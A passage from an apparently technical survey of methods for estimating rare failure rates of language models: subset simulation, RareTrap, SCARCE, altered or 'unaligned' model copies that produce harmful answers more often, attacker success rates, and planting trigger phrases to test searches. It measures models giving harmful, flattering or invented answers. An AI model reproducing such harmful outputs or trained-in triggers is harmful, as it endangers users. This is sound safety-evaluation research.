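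The evaluator first chooses a kind of proposal whose probabilities they can calculate. For templates, the cross-entropy method with independent gaps is a sensible start. For free token sequences, ITGIS is simpler and gives exact weights, while MHIS is worth the extra difficulty if the failure depends on combinations of tokens. If running the model takes a lot of compute, the evaluator can use a less demanding approximation of it to decide where to sample. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that the runs used to build such an approximation usually cannot be reused in the estimate.

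The evaluator should then keep some of the reference distribution in the proposal, a precaution called defensive sampling:

q′(x) = (1 − λ) q(x) + λ r(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the relative error in the drug example rises only from 6.1% to 6.5%. Defensive sampling helps with the earlier generator, which produced one kind of failure in half of its draws and another, equally common in reality, once in a billion. If a run of 10,000 draws happens to include the second kind, defensive sampling lowers the estimate from near 10% to about 0.1%, which is still far too high but a hundred times closer to the truth. Most runs would still miss the second kind entirely, because defensive sampling limits the damage from a missed failure region without helping to find it.

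The final estimate should use different samples from those used for tuning. Kim and colleagues reuse their tuning draws to save computation, which gives the right answer on average if each draw keeps the weight for the proposal that produced it. Using the final proposal's weights for old draws would make the estimate too low, because that proposal is more likely to draw the failures already found and so gives them weights that are too small. Stopping the tuning when the estimate looks right also introduces bias. Fixing the proposal and then drawing a fresh sample avoids both problems.

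Finally, the evaluator calculates p̂ from the fresh sample, with a confidence interval based on the spread of the weighted results. The evaluator should also report the number of failures and the largest weight, because an estimate that depends on two or three heavily weighted failures is unreliable even if its calculated error is small.

If the final sample contains no failures, the evaluator cannot apply the rule of three to all n draws, because most of them did not come from the reference distribution. Each draw from the mixture has at least a λp chance of being a failure, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/(λn). For 4,000 draws with λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.75%, ten times what it would be if all 4,000 draws came from the reference distribution.

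## Reaching rarer failures in stages, and allowing for random answers

Importance sampling uses failures already found to guide later draws, but if failures are very rare, the first round may contain none. Subset simulation starts with milder versions of the failure, which are common enough to find by chance, and works towards the real one in stages. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001, and engineers have used it since to estimate how often structures fail.

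### Subset simulation

The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close the model comes to failing on input x. Suppose that a failure is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, so the score is the length of the answer. With 100 inputs per stage, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 inputs from the reference distribution, run the model on each, and set the first threshold at the length of the tenth-longest answer.
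2. Keep the ten inputs that reach the threshold. Start a Markov chain from each, with the reference distribution as its target, and reject any move to an input whose answer is shorter than the threshold. Nine steps of each chain bring the total back to 100.
3. Set the next threshold at the tenth-longest of these answers, and repeat.
4. When at least ten of the current 100 inputs are failures, stop and count them.

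A failure passes every threshold, so its probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure | s ≥ Lₘ)

Every factor except the last is 0.1 by construction. Suppose a run completes three stages, with thresholds of 900, 1,700 and 8,000 tokens, and 25 of the next 100 inputs are failures. The estimated failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 25/100 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The run used the model 370 times. At that rate, direct Monte Carlo with 370 draws would find 0.09 failures on average.

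The errors of the stages add up. If the inputs within a stage were independent, each completed stage would contribute 0.9/(0.1 × 100) = 0.09 to the squared relative error and the last count would contribute 0.03, for a relative error of 55%. With 1,000 inputs per stage, the error would be 17% and the method would need 3,700 model runs, compared with about 133,000 for direct Monte Carlo at the same error. In practice the error is larger, because inputs from the same chain resemble each other. The difference in runs grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, again assuming independent inputs, an error of 28% takes about 8,200 runs, while direct Monte Carlo needs 12 billion.

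The method's weak point is that only a few inputs survive each stage. If some failures lie in a small region that contains none of the survivors, the chains can reach it only through inputs that all pass the current threshold. Often no such path exists, and the estimate then omits those failures.

### The first use on neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought this approach to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They used multilevel splitting, a 1951 method closely related to subset simulation, and kept the top tenth of samples at each stage.

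Their main test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 safety properties. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Direct Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples per property missed the violations for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172 and gave matching estimates wherever direct sampling was reliable. It took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for direct sampling.

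For the 328 safe properties, the thresholds would keep moving towards failure without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. A zero means that the run found no violation before reaching that limit.

Accuracy depended on how far the chains moved. The team ran 10,000 chains for 1,000 steps each at every stage, or ten million network runs per stage. CIFAR-10 photographs, with about four times as many input values as MNIST digits, needed longer chains for similar accuracy. Keeping more than a tenth of the samples biased the estimates, although in theory it should reduce random error. The bias probably arose because keeping more samples adds stages, and each stage starts from imperfectly mixed chains. Ten million runs per stage are practical for a network with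 six inputs but not for a large language model.

### RareTrap and a distribution over prompts

Webb and colleagues' chains took small random steps through continuous inputs, which prompts do not allow. RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues released in September 2026, moves through a continuous space and converts each position into a prompt. The conversion uses the token embeddings of a surrogate, an open language model that may be much smaller than the model under test:

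1. Draw a list z of 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, calculate a point in the surrogate's embedding space, e = μ + C^½ Q R z. Here R is a rotation specific to that position, and Q carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space. μ and C are the mean and covariance of the token embeddings, so the points are centred and spread roughly as real tokens are.
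3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and join the 40 tokens into a text.

The program draws Q and the rotations at random once and keeps them fixed. Each prompt therefore has a definite probability, equal to the share of draws from the normal distribution that lead to it, and anyone with the same surrogate and matrices can reproduce the distribution. Small changes in z tend to leave most tokens in place, so a Markov chain can explore the prompts. The tested model only has to return answers. But the conversion doesn't favour grammatical text, so the distribution poorly matches what people type.

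Eshra and colleagues measured two wasteful behaviours: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They calculated the repetition score as one minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, and set the threshold at 0.99. They tested ten open models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for length. Some of the length results follow.

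| Model | Surrogate | Probability of an overlong answer | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | itself | 30.5% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | itself | 54.5% | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| Mistral-7B | itself | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 1,900 |
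| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The Claude Sonnet 4.6 run resembles the worked example, with thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens before the final 20,000. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, a share that fell to about 30% by the fourth stage, so the estimate applies to the model and filter together. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

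Most of these events are not very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour and the program stopped there, having used only direct Monte Carlo. Only two of the 40 estimates were below one in 1,000. In four settings the team compared RareTrap with a larger direct sample, and the average of five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval each time. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. They also warn that ties can make the estimate too low. If 15% of the answers reach a threshold because many have exactly the same length, the program still multiplies by 0.1.

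### How far the surrogate decides the result

Changing the surrogate raised or lowered some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B and 0.088% with prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small surrogate from the same developer.

The conversion formula also matters. Eshra and colleagues used each model as its own surrogate and compared their formula with a simpler one that ignores the mean and covariance of the embeddings. The median answer from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 fell from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens.

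Eshra and colleagues accept that changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and they recommend using the same surrogate for every model being compared. That makes the comparison fair, but the size of the difference between models can still depend on which surrogate is chosen. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself under one surrogate and seven times as likely under the other. An evaluator should use several surrogates and trust only the differences that appear under all of them. None of these figures is an estimate of how often users will see the behaviour.

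### Learning a score from examples

Many failures, unlike length and repetition, have no natural scale on which a staged method could set intermediate thresholds. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether an agent deleted important data, which has a clear yes-or-no answer but nothing in between.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. It converts the examples into embeddings and scores a new case by how close it is to the bad ones. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual. On perturbed MNIST digits, where the true misclassification rate averaged 0.40%, the method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than a traditional version's. However, the traditional version had a badly set threshold and reported 0.96%, so better tuning would have narrowed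 the gap. A rate of 0.40% is also easy to measure directly.

For language models, Wang and colleagues estimated how often automated attackers get Llama-3.1-8B to break its safety rules. They supposed that a fraction η of users are attackers and that other users never cause a violation:

overall rate = η × success rate per attack

The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This is weak evidence that the method can find rare failures. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, and the overall rate is low only because the team multiplied the success rate by an assumed η as small as 0.001. An evaluator could measure the success rate with a few hundred direct trials and multiply it by η by hand.

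The correction step is also a problem. The program estimates the probability of a high score and multiplies it by precision divided by recall, both measured on labelled data from the target distribution. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals the probability of a violation divided by the probability of a high score, so data good enough to measure the ratio would give the violation rate directly. When the team took a correction fitted to one style of attack and applied it to another, the error was about 42%. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%.

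Under an assumption about each stage's estimate, SCARCE also guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is no more than 20 times too high, even if the evaluator stops early. The guarantee does not protect against an estimate that is too low, which is the error safety evaluators more often need to guard against.

### Random answers to the same question

So far, the randomness has come from the choice of input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random adds a second source of randomness, which taking only one answer per question mostly hides. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. For each question, they first took one answer in which the model always chose the most probable next token, then took 10,000 random answers.

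| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the questions. But if the judge makes such mistakes equally often for every model, Olmo's 17.9% is a rough upper limit on their effect, and they could explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

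Angell and colleagues apply the importance sampling estimator of the previous section to answers, to avoid drawing 10,000 of them per question. Their proposal is an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. The method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 500 answers. It also worked for measuring flattery and invented facts in answers to leading but harmless questions.

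The comparison excluded questions for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful, so it does not test the method's estimates of probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. Some of those estimates are much lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question to Phi-4. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

### Three other ways to reach rare answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) run a Markov chain over whole answers. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule, so the method needs only the texts and not their probabilities, as long as the model can continue a partly written answer. Chains that favor extreme scores more or less strongly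 cover different ranges of scores, and the team combines them much as histogram reweighting combines chains run at different temperatures.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to find how often it writes something very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, the chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could detect. Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable over and over, yet the model gave these repetitions a high probability. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

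Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues released in October 2026, shifts effort toward answers that look as if they might turn harmful while they are still in progress. Suppose the program has eight partial answers with a weight of 1/8 each, and only one looks as if it might turn harmful. The program replaces that one with four copies, each with a weight of 1/32, and reduces the other seven to four answers, each with a weight of 7/32. All eight then continue under the original model. If one of the four copies ends up harmful, it adds 1/32 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average however badly the program chooses which answers to copy, because each group keeps its total weight, but bad choices increase the random error.

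That judgement was difficult. On a story prompt that produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries, grouping partial answers by their current toxicity was less efficient than direct sampling. Grouping them first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Even then, estimates from runs of 14,336 answers averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself. Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the same test, more than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling.

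A clearer advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples stay useful if the definition of harm widens. When Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that about seven times as many answers counted as toxic, estimates from the ensemble's existing samples differed from the reference by 1% to 14%. Reusing the altered model's samples gave an estimate 58% too low, because those samples were concentrated on the original kind of answer.

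Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues, September 2026) trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original, and then reweights the copy's answers. The method requires a differentiable training signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, but no examples of the event.

Yang and colleagues mainly tested harmless events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular token appears among the next 50. At every position, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. They added up these probabilities along each answer until the token first appeared, then averaged the totals over many answers. This average gives the probability of the event, even if the token appears in none of the answers. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, estimates from about 1,100 weighted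 answers were within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Direct sampling needed about 92 million answers to do the same. Even including training, the method used more than 800 times less compute. For combinations of three tokens, the gain was at most 35-fold, and for the most common combinations the method needed far more compute than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' chains on single tokens. The chains worked for moderately rare tokens but never found any with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

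| Method | Access it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Eshra and colleagues, RareTrap | Answers, a graded score and a small open model | Probabilities down to 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 3,700 runs |
| Wang and colleagues, SCARCE | Labelled good and bad examples, and embeddings from any suitable model | 2.6% error against references uncertain by 28% |
| Angell and colleagues, altered model | Weights, and examples of harmful and harmless answers | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
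| Dorman and colleagues, chains of answers | Continuations of partial answers, and a smooth score | Far rarer scores for the same number of tokens |
| Liu, Didier and colleagues, weighted ensemble | Internal activations and a graded score | About half as many answers at 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues, iterative unalignment | Weights, gradients and a differentiable signal | Over 800 times less compute for single tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ |

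The gains in the last column are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks. A developer with full access should probably start with Angell and colleagues' method for harmful answers, since they tested it on real safety questions, and try iterative unalignment if nobody has yet seen an example of the failure. An outsider with only API access can use RareTrap, which varies the prompt. If the API can continue a partial answer, they can also use Dorman and colleagues' chains, which vary the answer.

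### Combining the two sources of chance

Let Q(c) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to input c. The deployment rate is the average of Q over the reference distribution:

P = Σ r(c) Q(c)

The following example divides a service's messages into three kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Chance of a harmful answer | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
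| Borderline | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Openly harmful | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 1.11 × 10⁻⁶. A service that handles a million independent messages a day would produce an average of 1.1 harmful answers a day, and at least one on 67% of days. Nine in ten of these answers would come from the openly harmful messages. The formula in SCARCE is a special case with two kinds of message, one of which never causes harm.

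Q can differ enormously between wordings of the same question. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewrite. If users chose each of the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's. Angell and colleagues also use such estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen questions, which a later section covers.

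These differences affect how an evaluator should spend a fixed number of model runs. With m inputs drawn from the reference distribution and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

V/m + W/(mk)

where V is the variance of Q between inputs and W is the average of Q(1 − Q). If each answer costs the same, one answer per input is best, because it makes m as large as possible. Suppose that one input in 1,000 produces a harmful answer 10% of the time and the others never do, so P is 10⁻⁴. With 100,000 model runs, one answer to each of 100,000 inputs gives a relative error of 32%. A hundred answers to each of 1,000 inputs gives 104%, and 37% of such samples would contain no dangerous input at all.

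Even measuring Q perfectly for each of those 1,000 inputs would leave an error of 100%. Sampling answers efficiently therefore improves a deployment estimate only if the evaluator also samples dangerous inputs often enough. One way to do this is to draw borderline and openly harmful messages more often than users send them, then weight them back to their real shares.

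## Checking whether the sampler has missed part of the space

A sampler's error bar comes from the inputs it has drawn, so it doesn't account for failures the sampler never reached. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers in two regions of its input space. Under the reference distribution, questions about a certain drug interaction have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and questions about a certain infant dose have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵. The evaluator knows only about the drug-interaction failures. Half of the draws from the proposal distribution are interaction questions, and one in a billion is an infant-dose question. Within each region, the proposal draws questions in the same proportions as the reference distribution.

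A run of 10,000 draws has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an infant-dose question.

| | Infant doses missed | One infant-dose question drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Estimated failure rate | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |
| Reported relative error | 1% | 100% |
| Effective sample size of the failures | about 5,000 | about 1 |
| Share of the estimate from the largest weight | 0.02% | 99.9999% |

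The average over all runs is 10⁻⁶ + 0.00001 × 0.9 = 10⁻⁵, so the estimator is unbiased. But almost every evaluator will get an estimate ten times too low, with an error bar of 1%. The true relative standard error across runs is about 28,500%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a variance calculated from the draws is inherently unreliable for judging whether a run has converged. They prove that the number of draws needed for a rare event is roughly exp(KL(q* ‖ q)), where q* is the reference distribution restricted to the failures. In this example, the formula gives about 100 million draws, which is too few because the infant-dose region appears only once in a billion draws. The formula is accurate when the log weights of the failures cluster around their average, but here they form two widely separated groups.

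Comparing the estimate with a direct sample can expose such an error. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested Twisted SMC, a method that steers a model towards harmful answers and then reweights them, on a request about illegal goods. Direct sampling put the rate of harmful answers at 0.25%, but five Twisted SMC runs of 1,024 samples each contained none and gave an estimate of zero. The same number of direct samples would have contained about 13. The comparison takes many more draws in the medical example. A million direct draws, a hundred times as many as in the original run, would contain about ten failures, whereas the estimate implies one.

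### Enumeration on a small copy

Before the main run, the evaluator can test the whole procedure on a problem small enough to enumerate. This can reveal a mistake in the formula or the program, but it cannot show whether the main run will be long enough.

The small copy is more useful if it contains a region that the evaluator's proposal misses. For example, a list of 100 million artificial questions could include 100 failures of one kind and 900 of another, the same rates as in the medical example. If the tuning procedure starts with information about only the first kind, the evaluator can see whether it finds the other 900.

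### Chains from different starting points

For Markov chains, the usual check is to start several from different inputs and compare them. The standard measure is R̂ ("R-hat"), which for long chains is

R̂ = √(1 + V/W)

where V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Suppose that two chains have average NLLs of 3.0 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then V is 0.08, W is 0.04 and R̂ is 1.7. If the averages were 3.00 and 3.02, R̂ would be 1.002. The classical limit is 1.1, and stricter ones are 1.05 and 1.01. *Split R̂*, which *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) describes, also compares the two halves of each chain, to catch a chain that is still drifting.

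A high R̂ can mean that chains have settled in separate regions or that they are all moving badly, and the value alone does not show which. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) calculates R̂ for every pair of chains and connects two chains if their value is below a limit such as 1.05. Separate groups of connected chains suggest separate regions. A chain with no connections may have found its own region or may be stuck, so the method needs at least two chains in each region. With eight chains and five regions that are equally likely to capture each chain, an average of 1.7 chains would be alone in their region.

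Chains with the same average NLL can contain different kinds of text, so the comparison should also include other quantities, such as the share of digits and punctuation. Evaluators can use Gu and colleagues' graph to require that two chains agree on every such quantity.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since chains also agree if they have all missed the same region. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) describes an experiment in which five chains all started in one of the target's regions and passed the test after 4,100 steps without finding another. In an example from *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), four chains stuck in the same place also passed, but a check that used the target density as well as the samples indicated that 88% of the distribution was missing.

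Varied starting points reduce this risk only if some of them lead to the missing region. If 1% of starting points lead there, eight chains will all miss it 92% of the time.

### Even visits

The test for even visits in Wang-Landau sampling can pass even when the sampler has missed whole ranges of output values, as the ResNet-18 run showed. It can also pass when the sampler has missed inputs within a bin. For example, if interaction questions and infant-dose questions both produce a logit of 7, a chain that visits only interaction questions still fills that bin.

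Counting round trips is a stricter test. Each time the chain travels from the most common output values to the rarest and back, it has another chance to enter a different region. A run with only two round trips has had few such chances, even if its histogram looks flat. Separately, the ceiling on log counts catches impossibly large ratios.

### Effective sample size and the largest weights

For weighted samples, the usual estimate of the effective sample size is

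ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 99 draws each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the sum is 198, the sum of squares is 9,900, and the ESS is about 4. The heavy draw has half of the total weight. An evaluator who sees this should distrust the estimate and improve the proposal.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) lists several defects of the effective sample size (ESS) formula. It never gives a value below 1, even when the estimator has infinite variance and the true ESS is zero. It also ignores the quantity being estimated, so the same draws get the same ESS for an average NLL and for a failure rate, even if they are good for estimating the first and useless for the second. After resampling, when all draws have equal weights, the formula gives an ESS equal to the number of draws, even if they are all copies of one input.

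*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) gives an example from Pinterest, which uses sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. When the team simulated a decline in the quality of the risk score that guides the sampling, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the ESS hardly changed. The team therefore also monitors the number of violations found.

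Checking only the largest weight can miss a problem spread over several large ones. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights (300 in a sample of 10,000) and calculates a number called k̂, which is higher when very large weights are more common. It recommends a warning if k̂ exceeds 0.7. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) still uses this limit for samples of more than 2,000 draws.

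None of these numbers would reveal a problem in a typical run of the medical example. All 5,000 or so failures have the same weight, so the ESS is high, the largest weight is negligible and there is no heavy tail to fit. A proposal made of several parts can fail in the same way. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that all the parts can collapse onto one region while the weights still look reliable, and proposes a measure of how many parts are really different. An estimate that fails these weight checks is probably wrong, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is right.

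### Planted failures

An evaluator can test the search by planting failures whose probability is known. With the template about two drugs, a colleague could secretly choose another pair of drugs and a range of 20 ages, and program the judge to count those questions as failures. These are 20 of the 20 million questions, so they should add 10⁻⁶ to the estimate. The colleague repeats this with other drugs and ages and counts how many of the planted regions the sampler finds. If it finds all of 20 independently chosen regions, the 95% upper limit on the share of such regions that it misses is about 14%.

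Changing the judge is enough to test a method that learns only from the judge's verdicts, such as the cross-entropy method. Testing a gradient-guided sampler requires a failure in the model itself, because a rule in the judge has no effect on the model's gradients. The evaluator could train a copy of the model to give a code phrase in response to certain inputs. This training might also make the model give the phrase in response to other inputs, so the evaluator has to check the phrase's probability separately. Wu and Hilton avoided this complication by choosing tokens that their models already produced and measuring how often they appeared with billions of direct samples.

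Planted failures also help show how strongly a clean result supports the conclusion that a model is safe. Kaur considers a search with a 90% chance of finding harm in an unsafe model and a 10% chance in an acceptably safe one. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the chances are instead 90% and 85%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. An evaluator who knows only the search's success rate on unsafe models can't tell these cases apart.

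The main limitation of planting failures is that real ones may be harder to find. People tend to plant failures they can imagine, and a proposal designed by similar people may cover those failures because its designers could imagine them too. At the extreme, no practical search could find a failure that depends on a particular SHA-256 output.

### Estimating the probability of unseen kinds

Failures that appear only once in a sample provide evidence about those that do not appear at all. Suppose that an evaluator sorts 2,000 dangerous answers from a chatbot's logs into kinds, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next dangerous answer will be of a new kind is

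unseen mass ≈ s/n = 12/2,000 = 0.6%

where s is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of observations. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 2,000 answers. Its kind is missing from the other 1,999 only if that kind appeared once. This is true of 12 of the answers, so a randomly chosen answer would have been new 0.6% of the time.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) checked the formula on simulated software with 20 equally common defects. After 25 observations, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true unseen mass was 27.7%. After 50, the figures were 8.1% and 7.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. It was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of individual samples after 25 observations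 and 57% after 50.

The accuracy depends mainly on the number of observations, n. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/n on the average squared error, however many kinds there are. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is at most about one percentage point. That is accurate enough to tell whether 5% of failures are of unknown kinds, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a kind with a probability of one in a million. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with much less bias, but bias is a small part of the problem, only 1.6 percentage points in the simulation with 25 observations.

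Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and security flaws. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is like an animal, and its path through the program's code is like the animal's species. If a million inputs have been run and 50 paths were taken exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a new path. If every undiscovered flaw lies on a new path, the chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than that.

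Böhme tested the approach by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias, which fell as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL violates the formula's assumption of independent draws. AFL generates new inputs from those that led to earlier discoveries.

The estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester finds a flaw that the tester missed. An attacker with a different fuzzer samples from a different distribution. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can interpret their estimate as a risk to users only because their observations represent users' encounters with defects.

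In the medical example, a typical run finds about 5,000 failures, all of one kind, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. That estimate is almost exactly right for the proposal distribution, where only one draw in a billion is an infant-dose question, but nine in ten of the dangerous answers users get are of the kind the run missed.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to the total probability of situations observed fewer times than a chosen minimum. A model may still be unreliable in a situation it has been tested on only once or a few times.

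### Whether coverage measures predict faults

Another approach measures how much of the model or the input space a test set has covered. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It resembles a standard measure in software testing, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. But a neural network usually runs all of its calculations on every input, so activating a neuron once reveals little about how it behaves on other inputs.

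Most of the evidence suggests that coverage measures are a poor guide to what a test set has missed. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can activate close to 100% of a network's neurons, but further inputs still reveal unusual behaviour. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage measures in 210 combinations of measure, model, dataset and test-set size, and concluded that they were not a good indicator of how many faults a test set finds.

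A more elaborate measure, Sign-Sign Coverage, did no better in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Across 200 test sets, its correlation with the share of adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. Every set had 1,000 images, so differences in size could not have produced the correlation. The result covers only one network and one kind of attack.

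*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reported a more positive result for NLC, a measure based on the joint behaviour of all the neurons in a layer. NLC correlated with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), disputes this. NLC has no maximum value, so a tester can't tell what share of the testing is done, and the review argues that it is not a coverage measure. The review also criticises the original evaluation for comparing NLC with an improvised ranking of test sets.

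Combinatorial coverage of an autoencoder's latent space ignores unrealistic inputs, which can inflate neuron coverage. Dola and colleagues found that it also responded more to differences between test sets than neuron-based measures did. But its near-perfect correlation with the number of faults is weak evidence, as explained earlier. An evaluator can use a coverage map to find kinds of input that a test set lacks, but a high coverage score is not evidence that few failures remain.

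### Errors by the judge

Even a sampler that reaches every region gives a wrong answer if the judge makes mistakes. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true failure rate θ is 10⁻⁶, the judge's false-positive rate f is 10⁻⁴, and the judge recognises every failure. The measured rate is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 100 times too high, and 99 of every 100 flagged answers are harmless. False alarms are also a problem when failures are much more common. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

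False alarms can distort the estimate even more in a weighted sample. In the earlier example with 4,000 questions about pairs of drugs, the dangerous questions had a weight of 0.000016, but about a quarter of the draws contained neither suspected drug and had a weight of about 4. A single false alarm among those draws adds 4/4,000 = 0.1% to the estimate, a thousand times the true rate. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, this would happen in about one run in ten. Dobi and colleagues have human experts check the flagged items that influence the result most, which should catch these false alarms.

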